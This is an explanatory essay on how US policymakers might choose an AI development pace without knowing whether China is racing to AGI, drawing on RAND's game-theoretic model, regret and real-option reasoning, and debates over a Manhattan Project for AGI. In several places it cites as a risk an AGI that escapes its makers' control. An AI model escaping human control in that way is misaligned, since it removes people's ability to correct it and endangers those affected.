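# Choosing US AI policy without knowing whether China is pursuing AGI: robust decision making, real options and hedging

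## What the United States must choose before it knows China's aim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most or all of the cognitive work people do, but definitions vary. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organization RAND, defines it as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses a lower standard of human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Since September 2026, an executive order has required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms have the same legal meaning, according to *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a briefing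 by the law firm Arnold & Porter. A White House statement about "super intelligence" is therefore about AI in general, not AGI.

Leading American AI companies are open about wanting to build AGI. It is much less clear whether the Chinese state wants to get there first, but Washington still has to set a pace for American development. In a Foreign Affairs essay that also appears as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman point out that the government neither owns the leading laboratories nor decides what they build. It influences the pace indirectly, through export controls, tax credits, research grants, permits, purchases and official statements that affect where investors put their money.

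Misjudging China's aim in either direction would hurt the United States. If Washington speeds up and China was never racing, the United States spends heavily to beat a rival that isn't competing for the same prize. It also takes on more of the dangers that Abraham and colleagues list: an AGI that its makers cannot control, non-experts using AGI to create weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers that escalates to conflict. If Washington holds back and China is racing, China may reach AGI first and gain the first-mover advantage: influence over technical standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military strength. Sullivan and Feldman warn of both mistakes, writing that strategies built on wrong assumptions "will waste resources and could cost the United States its lead".

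### Racing, monitoring and restraint

Racing means speeding up AGI development at the expense of risk reduction, so spending more on AI is not racing if safety work keeps up. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose between a Baseline strategy and a faster Accelerated one, and a country can always go faster by moving resources away from risk mitigation. A concrete American measure is what Sullivan and Feldman call a Manhattan Project 2.0, which would involve public resources, very close coordination between government and industry, military-style secrecy, and perhaps wider use of the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that gives the president broad authority over industry for national defense. They raise it for a future in which China is racing, AI far beyond human ability is within reach, and a breakthrough is hard to copy. If China is not racing, they expect the United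 States probably would not need it.

Restraint means keeping development to a pace that safety work can match. RAND's Baseline is its mildest form. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models, the most capable ones, before their public release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). This is very weak restraint, because companies can decline to take part and the check comes after the developer has already built the model. A stronger version would slow development itself.

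Monitoring means keeping to the ordinary pace while watching for signs that China is racing, and being ready to speed up if they appear. To help with the watching, CNAS recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for frontier systems. Planners call an observable event or number a signpost if they choose it in advance and agree to revise the policy if they see it. Readiness matters as much as watching, because a government without spare chips, power or legal authority could not act on the signs it saw.

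Washington is currently pursuing safety measures, AI leadership and limited cooperation with China at the same time. On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety policies, audits and outside evaluations, and on October 4 President Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America in the lead. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he and Xi Jinping also agreed in September on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, although Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions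 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These two agreements with China may be useful, but neither would tell Washington what China is trying to build.

### What China might be aiming at

The Chinese state may be racing to AGI, making sacrifices to reach it before the United States. It may be developing AI at an ordinary pace, with AGI as a possible result. Or it may not be seeking AGI at all, and may instead be focused on spreading existing AI through its economy and exports while copying American breakthroughs as they appear.

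Informed observers disagree about whether China is pursuing AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the race a "misleading narrative", while the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* takes the opposite view. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

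### Why a forecast of Chinese intent is a weak basis for policy

An insurer covering ten thousand houses does not know which will burn, but it can use decades of fire records to set a premium. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this kind of situation risk and contrasted it with uncertainty, where numerical probabilities describe the unknowns poorly.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), another RAND study, uses a broader concept, deep uncertainty, a phrase taken from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Under the study's own definition, a choice is deeply uncertain if analysts do not know, or decision makers disagree about, at least one of three things: the model that connects actions to outcomes, the probabilities of the key variables in that model, and how to value the possible outcomes.

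The American choice about AGI is deeply uncertain in every respect. There is no agreed model of whether a lead in AGI would last or whether a rival could copy it within months. No AGI race has happened before, so there is no record of how often a country in China's position joins one. Two officials could also agree on every fact and still prefer different policies, because one most fears Chinese dominance and the other most fears a system that nobody can control.

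A better forecast of what China intends would help, but forecasts of this sort have a poor record. Some succeed, but the main problem is that nobody can tell beforehand which ones will. Lempert and colleagues describe how the American Press Association asked 74 commentators in 1893 what life would be like in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission, while another expected three hours to be a long day's work, and a reader in 1893 had no way to know which of them to believe.

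Planners can design the best policy for the most likely future, but that policy may fail if a less likely future arrives. A more careful approach weights every future by its probability, so that a one-in-five chance that China is racing to build AGI still affects the decision. This approach needs probabilities the parties accept, and Lempert and colleagues warn that the process may end in gridlock when several people share a decision and cannot agree on the assumptions. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that advice built on prediction can often undermine trust in such conditions. That could easily happen in a dispute where each camp can cite its own China experts.

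China's intent can also change. Sullivan and Feldman allow that China may have no perfectly coherent national plan and that its institutions may act differently from one another. They expect Beijing's choice to depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is progressing and how hard it thinks catching up would be. If the United States reached superintelligence (AI that far outpaces humans), they think China would probably switch to racing overnight. A correct forecast could therefore become wrong by the time the policy takes effect, possibly because of the policy itself.

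Probabilities can still help. Lempert and colleagues find them more helpful late in an analysis, once only a few uncertainties still matter, and suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. If a policy looks best whether the chance that China is racing is 10 percent or 60 percent, the government can act without waiting for experts to agree. This approach underlies robust decision making, RAND's method of running policies through many simulated futures to find where each one fails. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

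### Regret, robustness, option value and no-regret moves

Four ideas are central to choosing without a forecast, and a garden party can illustrate them. On Monday, the host of a Saturday party has to decide about a tent, which costs $1,000 to hire. If it rains and there is no tent, the ruined food and furniture will cost her $3,000. The hire company also offers to hold a tent for her until Thursday, when she will have a reliable weather forecast, for a fee of $150 on top of the hire price. These figures are invented.

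| Choice on Monday | Cost if it rains | Cost if it stays dry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire the tent | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Do without | $3,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Pay to hold it, decide on Thursday | $1,150 | $150 | $150 |

Regret is the gap between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. If it rains, the best choice was to hire the tent on Monday for $1,000, so doing without has a regret of $2,000. If it stays dry, the best choice was to do without, and the hired tent has a regret of $1,000. Lempert and colleagues, following the statistician L. J. Savage, write the regret of a strategy *j* in a future *f* as

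Regret(*j*, *f*) = max over *j′* of Performance(*j′*, *f*) − Performance(*j*, *f*)

where *j′* runs through all the available strategies. They calculate it separately for each set of values that the parties hold. A host who minds wet guests more than wasted money would fill in a different table. No probability of rain appears anywhere in the formula, which is why regret appeals to people who cannot agree on one.

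Paying to hold the tent is not the cheapest choice in either kind of weather, but it is never more than $150 above the cheapest, which makes it robust. A robust policy performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of plausible futures, so its regret stays small across them. A rational person need not prefer robustness. Lempert and colleagues concede that an entrepreneur chasing great wealth, or a leader who thinks the nation is owed redress, may care more about the few futures with enormous gains. An American official who sees the first AGI as a prize that comes only once might reason the same way.

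Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Unlike regret, it can't be calculated without a probability. Suppose the chance of rain is one in four. If the host must decide on Monday, her cheaper choice is to do without the tent, at an average cost of $750 (a quarter of $3,000). If she could wait until Thursday for free, she would hire the tent only when rain was coming, at an average cost of $250. Waiting is therefore worth $500 to her, and she can buy the right to wait for $150. This is a real option, which is the right, but not the duty, to take a costly step later, when more is known. Companies value flexibility in factories and research projects in a similar way, using tools that analysts first developed for financial options. The host's option is worth nothing if the forecast is no better by Thursday or if the company has hired out its last tent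 to someone else.

A no-regret move is a measure worth taking in every future considered. The host can buy a $20 folding table and put the food on her covered porch, out of the sun on a dry day and out of the rain on a wet one. The table is worth $20 in either case, so she can buy it before deciding about the tent. She still has to make that decision, because the table won't keep her guests dry if it rains.

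### Race, wait or hedge

For AGI, racing is like hiring the tent on Monday, restraint is like doing without one, and monitoring is like paying for the hold. The comparison understates the harm of an unneeded race, which makes the technology itself more dangerous, whereas an unneeded tent only wastes money.

One camp would race whatever China intends, arguing that coming second would be worse than the added risk of racing. Another would put off the expensive and hard-to-reverse steps until there is better evidence that China is racing. A third would hedge by starting now on measures that do tolerably well under any of the three Chinese aims, and by preparing others to use if the evidence about China's aim changes.

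Much of the disagreement comes down to two questions of fact. The first is whether the United States could tell that China was racing to build AGI in time to respond. The case for waiting depends on that. The second is whether American racing would change what China does, since it might persuade Beijing to start racing too.

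## A worked model of racing, restraint and monitoring

Unlike the weather, a rival has reasons for what it does. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, starts from those reasons. Abraham and colleagues built a game for two countries that both want AGI. It is small enough to work through by hand, and with one change it can also cover the case where China isn't seeking AGI.

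### RAND's two-country game

Each country chooses Baseline or Accelerated once, without seeing the other's choice. Exactly one of them then develops AGI. Four quantities settle what each can expect:

- *A* is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which adopts the technology later.
- *x* is the chance that a Baseline country finishes first against an Accelerated one. It is below one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
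- *c* is the cost of the added danger. Both countries bear it if either of them accelerates.

Both bear *c* even if the careful country wins the race, because the model assumes that speeding up raises the danger for everyone. Much of what follows depends on that assumption. The expected payoffs to one country are:

| Its own choice | Rival on Baseline | Rival on Accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
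| Accelerated | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, the country loses *c* whatever it does, so the only effect of its own acceleration is to raise its chance of coming first from *x* to one half. Coming first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*, so the gain from accelerating is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If the rival stays on Baseline, accelerating raises the country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*, an improvement of the same size and value as before. But accelerating now also creates a cost, *c*, that would not arise if both countries stayed on Baseline, so the net gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

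If the gain from speed exceeds *c*, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, which game theorists call a dominant choice. Both countries therefore accelerate, and each ends up worse off by *c* than if both had stayed on Baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Its name comes from a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each does better by betraying the other, though both would do better if both kept quiet.

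If *c* exceeds the gain from speed, each country does best by matching its rival's choice, whether Baseline or Accelerated. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. Both countries prefer the outcome in which neither races, but each will race if it expects the other to.

With *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, the gain from speed is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* = 10 and a coordination game when *c* = 30. These figures and all the results derived from them below are illustrative. They are not estimates and do not come from RAND.

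### If the countries can choose again

Governments revisit their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose repeatedly. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both players defect in every round. They defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterward. Since they will defect then anyway, cooperating in the round before gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. When there is no known last round, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defection later.

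AGI needs a slightly different treatment because its arrival ends the game, and nobody knows in which round that will happen. In the RAND version, each round passes without AGI with probability *p*, and in the meantime both countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. Let *C* be what each earns per round if both keep to Baseline, and *F* what a country earns if it accelerates alone. If each country must stick to one strategy until AGI arrives, mutual Baseline is stable when

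((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

With *c* = 10 and a one-in-five chance of AGI in each round (*p* = 0.8), the left side is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Each country's payoff per round under Baseline then has to be only slightly higher than its payoff from accelerating alone. This condition is easier to meet when AGI is further away, because the payoffs before it arrives count for more.

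Countries are more likely to hold back if they can react to each other. Suppose both keep to Baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This example leaves out interim earnings and keeps *c* at 10. The country that accelerates first has an expected payoff of 72 if AGI arrives in that round, and 60 if it arrives later, when both are racing. With a one-in-five chance of AGI per round, accelerating first is worth 62.4 on average, compared with 70 for keeping to Baseline. The threat of a permanent race can therefore sustain restraint, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

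But a country can only punish cheating it can see, as Abraham and colleagues point out. Repetition also may not help in every game. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other, and finds that repeated play makes the competition worse.

### A rival that may not be competing

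In the RAND game, neither country sees the other's move, but both have the same information and the same view of AGI's benefits and risks. Washington could therefore put itself in Beijing's place and, at least in the prisoner's dilemma, work out what China will do. In reality, Washington can't do this because it doesn't know whether Beijing wants AGI.

Game theorists usually represent such ignorance by letting chance assign a player a type that only the player knows. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) does this for a state that may be restrained or aggressive, where an aggressive state would use a decisive lead in AI to violate another state's sovereignty. For the American choice, the hidden type is whether China is seeking AGI. If it isn't, the United States is sure to be first. The United States then gets 100 on Baseline but 100 − *c* on Accelerated, because a rushed system is dangerous even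 without a rival.

With *c* = 30, the payoffs to the United States are:

| American policy | China racing | China at ordinary pace | China not seeking AGI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28 | 70 | 100 | 12 |
| Accelerated | 40 | 52 | 70 | 30 |

Accelerating is better by 12 if China is racing, and worse by 18 or 30 if it isn't. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) write that decision theorists broadly agree on the first step in making a choice like this, which is to discard any action if another does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. This step eliminates neither policy here. For the remaining choice, Dominitz and Manski find reasonable ways to proceed, but no single best one.

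One of these is maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst outcome. Economists usually consider maximin very cautious, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, describes maximin's results as often too conservative. Here, however, the worst outcome is 28 on Baseline and 40 on Accelerated, so a government that followed maximin would race and choose the dangerous technology.

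This is odd, and it gets odder as *c* rises. If *c* is 300, the added danger outweighs everything either country could win. Yet maximin still favors racing by 12, because the worst outcomes are −242 for Baseline and −230 for Accelerated. The worst case for both policies is that China races, and the model then subtracts *c* from the US payoff whatever the United States does. The size of the catastrophe therefore cancels out of the comparison, much as it does in the timing model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). This is a reason to distrust maximin here, at least for anyone who thinks American restraint would lower the danger somewhat even if China raced.

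Under minimax regret, a government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which lead to the same choice only in special cases. Baseline's largest regret is 12, if China is racing, and Accelerated's is 30, if China never wanted AGI. A government that followed minimax regret would stay on Baseline.

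By expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability, accelerating is the better policy once the chance that China is racing passes 60 percent, provided that the alternative is a China at an ordinary pace. If the alternative to a racing China is one that isn't seeking AGI, the chance has to pass about 71 percent, because an unneeded race costs more against a country that wasn't competing. With all three possibilities open, racing has the higher expected value when

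(gain from speed) × (chance that China is competing at all) > *c* × (chance that China is not racing)

The United States benefits from speed only if it has a competitor, and its racing adds danger only if China wouldn't have created the same danger anyway. An official who puts the chance that China is racing at 20 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent would both choose Baseline over racing.

A smaller danger makes racing more attractive. With *c* = 10, Baseline scores 48 against a China that is racing, 70 against one competing at an ordinary pace and 100 against one that isn't seeking AGI. Accelerated scores 60, 72 and 90. Racing is now better by 12 and by 2 against the two competing rivals, as it should be in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is still worse by 10 against a China that isn't seeking AGI. Racing is therefore dominant only if China is certainly competing. If Washington were sure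 that China wasn't racing, but unsure whether it was competing at an ordinary pace or not at all, the chance that it was competing would have to exceed 83 percent for racing to be the better choice.

Minimax regret also favors racing when *c* = 10, because the largest regret is 10 for Accelerated and 12 for Baseline. The largest regret is always *c* for Accelerated and the gain from speed for Baseline, so the rule switches exactly where the game changes from a coordination game to a prisoner's dilemma. A government can use this rule without assigning probabilities to Chinese intent, but it still has to judge how dangerous racing is.

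### What monitoring adds

Suppose that watching and standing ready cost 2, that the United States would detect a racing China 70 percent of the time, and that it would raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time if China were not racing. After an alarm it accelerates, and otherwise it stays on Baseline. Against a racing China it can then expect

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 28 − 2 = 34.4

With *c* back at 30, the same calculation gives 66.2 against a China moving at an ordinary pace and 95 against one that isn't seeking AGI. Monitoring isn't the best policy in any of the three futures, but its largest regret is 5.6, less than half of Baseline's. If the only possibilities are that China is racing or moving at an ordinary pace, monitoring has the highest expected value when the chance of racing is between about 37 and 72 percent. Below that range, monitoring isn't worth its cost and false alarms, and above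 it Washington would do better to race at once.

A government that followed maximin would race anyway. Against a racing China, racing from the start gives a payoff of 40, while monitoring would give only 38 even with perfect detection, because monitoring itself lowers the payoff.

Worse detection reduces the advantage. The table below keeps false alarms at 10 percent and the cost at 2. The last column assumes that China is either racing or moving at an ordinary pace.

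| Chance of detecting a racing China | Payoff if China is racing | Largest regret | Chance of racing at which monitoring has the highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36.8 | 5.0 | 30% to 82% |
| 70% | 34.4 | 5.6 | 37% to 72% |
| 50% | 32.0 | 8.0 | 49% to 64% |
| 30% | 29.6 | 10.4 | None |
| 10% | 27.2 | 12.8 | None |

The range in the last column disappears when detection falls below about 38 percent, but minimax regret still favors monitoring until detection falls to about 17 percent. Between those levels, the rule can be misleading because it favors monitoring even when another option has a higher expected value. At 30 percent detection, for example, monitoring has the smallest maximum regret, but at least one of Baseline and racing has a higher expected value whatever probabilities Washington assigns to the three Chinese aims.

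Better detection can't bring the largest regret below 5, because if China isn't seeking AGI, a false alarm would still lead the United States to start a needless race one time in ten. If the false alarm rate rose to one in three, the largest regret would be 12, no better than Baseline's, even with perfect detection. An intelligence service under pressure never to miss a Chinese AGI project might well produce more false alarms.

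The calculation also assumes that accelerating after an alarm works as well as accelerating from the start. If a late start recovers only half of the lost ground, a 70 percent chance of detection is worth no more than a 35 percent chance of detection on the first day, and monitoring is no longer a contender for the highest expected value. The model can't settle the factual question of whether American intelligence could do better than this.

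Monitoring performs fairly well even when racing is less dangerous. With *c* = 10, its largest regret is still 5.6, compared with 10 for racing and 12 for Baseline. Monitoring becomes pointless only if China is certainly competing, because racing would then be the better policy whatever the monitors reported.

### How much rests on the model's assumptions

Abraham and colleagues list a dozen or so ways reality could differ from their game. The fixed cost *c* may matter most for the results above. They assume that one racing country creates all the danger and a second adds none, and they acknowledge that a different assumption would change the game. Suppose the cost is 30 if one country races and 45 if both do. Against a racing China, the payoff is then 25 for racing and 28 for Baseline. This makes Baseline better than racing in all three futures, so every rule described above ranks it higher.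 In the example, this happens whenever the second racer adds more than 12 to the cost.

Accelerating may also add less risk than the model assumes, which would make *c* smaller and the case for racing stronger. Alternatively, haste might cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls development, so that a country that races gains less of a lead than it expected.

The value of being first is also uncertain. A country that comes second may benefit from the leader's work, and if *B* were larger than *A*, there would be no reason to race. The model combines the gains from inventing AGI with the gains from spreading it through the economy. Abraham and colleagues note evidence that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models while China concentrates on adoption. A country that is very good at adoption would have a high *B*, and raising *B* from 40 to 80 in the example cuts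 the gain from speed from 12 to 4. The prize and the danger may grow together, because a more powerful system would probably do more harm if it went wrong.

The two countries are identical in the game, but in reality one may gain more from coming first or be better able to push the risks onto others. They may also interpret the same evidence differently, move at different times, or face private companies and other states with plans of their own. AGI might also never arrive, although it always does in the basic model.

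Adding a China that isn't seeking AGI removes one of these simplifications but introduces another. The three-column tables treat China's aim as fixed, so American racing can't move China from one column to another. They also leave out any Chinese aim that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski describe decision theory as a way to handle "known unknowns", because the analyst has to list the possible futures before starting.

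### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

The title of the RAND report refers to a prisoner's dilemma, and people who favor racing often describe the contest with China in similar terms. Papenhausen (2026) argues in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* that the label is usually wrong. He is responding to the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that AGI can't be deterred as nuclear weapons can, because building it and "firing" it are the same act. Ash reasons that a country that holds back has no way to retaliate, so holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

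In Papenhausen's game, each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. If both pause, nothing happens and both get zero. A side that builds alone wins *W* if its system stays under control, and both sides suffer a loss of size *D* if it doesn't. Let *q* be the chance of losing control. Building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is less than zero when

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

Above that threshold, each side prefers to pause if the other will, so the game is a stag hunt, a standard coordination game. The threshold is 50 percent, close to Ash's figure, if doom is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. Papenhausen notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more.

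The RAND model also becomes a coordination game when the danger is large enough, so Papenhausen's argument doesn't refute it. The two games define restraint differently. In the RAND game, AGI still arrives when both countries choose Baseline, and one of them still comes second, so the fear of losing remains. Restraint in Papenhausen's game is a full pause, so nobody loses if both sides choose it, and his threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. But a full pause also makes cheating more tempting, because a country that races while its rival is paused is sure to win. Setting *x* to zero in the RAND example raises the gain from speed from 12 to 30.

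Others have reached similar conclusions by different routes. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, premises that might justify an American race. They argue that, on these premises, a race would raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control, so the situation is a trust dilemma in which cooperation is the better strategy. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country.

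*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that builds partly on the RAND model, lets one country be ahead and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It finds four kinds of outcome. If both countries think the harm from a catastrophe would be very high, each pauses whatever the other does. If they think it would be low, they race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, they may face a problem of trust, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. This last outcome, which would be uncomfortable for the United States if it is ahead, can't arise in RAND's game because the countries there are identical.

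Defenders of the prisoner's dilemma can reply that governments don't weigh catastrophe as these authors do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a prospective one. By this measure, a state that pauses while its rival continues always loses security. The dilemma follows almost automatically because the formula has no term for catastrophe. The formula could still accurately describe how leaders think, which is what matters for predicting whether they will race. Roussel and colleagues say that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, though they expect it to grow as more people come to fear a loss of control. In Root's later games, accumulating shared risks could also create the conditions for cooperation.

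A reader commenting on Papenhausen's post challenges the ratio of *D* to *W* instead. If the winner gets to shape the whole future, the benefit of winning might equal or exceed the harm of doom, which would raise the threshold back to 50 percent or higher.

Defenders can also grant that the race is a coordination game and still recommend racing. Mutual racing is stable in a coordination game too, and Papenhausen agrees that verification and assurance are the hard part. With *c* = 30, an American government that sees an 80 percent chance that China is racing, and otherwise expects it to keep an ordinary pace, should race, just as it would in a prisoner's dilemma. But convincing evidence that China was keeping an ordinary pace would give the United States a reason to slow down in the coordination game, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would go on racing against the slower opponent.

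## The case for racing whatever China intends

Some people want the United States to race to AGI without waiting to learn what China intends. They point out that a government can change its intentions in a week, but chip factories, power plants and data centers take years to build, so a country that waits for proof that China is racing may be unable to catch up. They also fear that the country that comes second could stay behind permanently, and they think a lead in AI is worth having even without a rival. These claims lead to different decision rules, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

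### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The most prominent official call for a race came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the USCC made 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a higher standard than RAND's or CNAS's.

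The commission wanted Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that moves defense orders ahead of commercial ones. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. As worded, the recommendation doesn't depend on China having its own AGI program.

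Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, explained his reasoning to Axios (2025) after the Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn attention to China's progress. He had told his colleagues that China's progress could surprise them at any moment and that they shouldn't rely on intelligence agencies to find out about it. When the interviewer asked about humans losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. Another commissioner, Randall Schriver, worried more about Americans being "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

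Kuiken assumes the worst about China. He tells planners to take a Chinese surprise as given and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He is less pessimistic about the technology. If he also assumed the worst about controlling AGI, he would have to compare two disasters, and he could still favor racing only if American restraint did little to lower the danger, as in the RAND model.

His distrust of intelligence also doesn't justify racing on its own. In the worked example, poor detection ruled out monitoring, but Washington still had to choose between racing and keeping to an ordinary pace. Racing was better only if China was probably racing, and being unable to see what China is doing is not evidence that it is.

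Two years later, private companies still run American AGI development, and the commission has put other proposals first. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new organization to strengthen export controls (Breaking Defense, 2025). The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) also includes a plan to make Chinese customers rent many advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying them, and a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. The reasoning for the quantum goal is very close to Kuiken's. The commission presumed that China was racing to build quantum computers that can break codes, that it was probably hiding its best work, and that coming first could have irreversible consequences. The commission classified another recommendation on technology competition, so outsiders can't tell whether that one returns to AGI.

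Schriver now chairs the USCC, and Kuiken is its vice-chair. The commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) in November. As summarized in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report's AI proposals concern security checks on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a requirement that exporters prove their chip sales to China don't use up capacity that America needs.

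### Racing to end the uncertainty

The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason. She argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals have or intend. Her chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

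Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Uncertainty makes the dilemma worse, because states that can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume they are offensive. Between 1945 and 1962, American and Soviet leaders were deeply unsure of each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because developers' progress is in datasets, private code and computing clusters. The longer this uncertainty lasts, Kreps reasons, the more chances governments have to misjudge each other. She also thinks AGI could make crises safer. Leaders could use it to simulate how sanctions or a blockade would play out, and rivals with similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

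Kreps compares total risk over time, so her argument doesn't require China to be racing, but it does depend on how racing affects the risk in each year. Suppose, using invented figures, that the uncertain period would last 20 years, with a 2 percent chance of a major war in each. The chance of at least one war is then about a third. If racing shortens the period to ten years, the chance falls to 18 percent. But if racing also doubles the yearly risk to 4 percent, the total risk is no lower, because the chance over ten years is again about a third.

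How much time racing could save is also disputed. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, who argues against unbridled competition in the same collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, unless there is a significant effort to prevent it. If he is even roughly right, racing could save little time. The uncertainty may also continue after AGI arrives, because CNAS warns that its emergence might be neither discrete nor observable.

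Kreps's version of acceleration is very different from a Manhattan Project, whose secrecy would prolong the uncertainty she wants to end. She assumes that governments can see enough of each other's benchmark results and training runs to follow progress, and she suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use to make this possible. She wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon for whoever gets it first, but she admits that China might see an advantage in secrecy and that a state that opened up alone could lose out.

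### The administration's position

The Trump administration treats the race as a fact. On its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, it describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits.

If China were very likely to be racing to AGI, the United States would usually do better in expectation by racing too. But the administration describes a contest to have the largest AI ecosystem. China could compete in that contest by selling ordinary AI around the world, without seeking AGI, so evidence that it is competing there is only weak evidence that it is racing to AGI.

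The claim about benefits is closer to a dominance argument, because a large AI ecosystem would benefit the United States whatever China did. This is a good argument for building power plants and selling American AI abroad, but a weaker one for rushing to AGI. If China isn't seeking AGI, the United States will be first anyway, and hurrying only brings the benefits sooner. Earlier economic growth or medical advances might be worth the added danger, but an official would have to justify that on the merits of AGI, not by competition with China.

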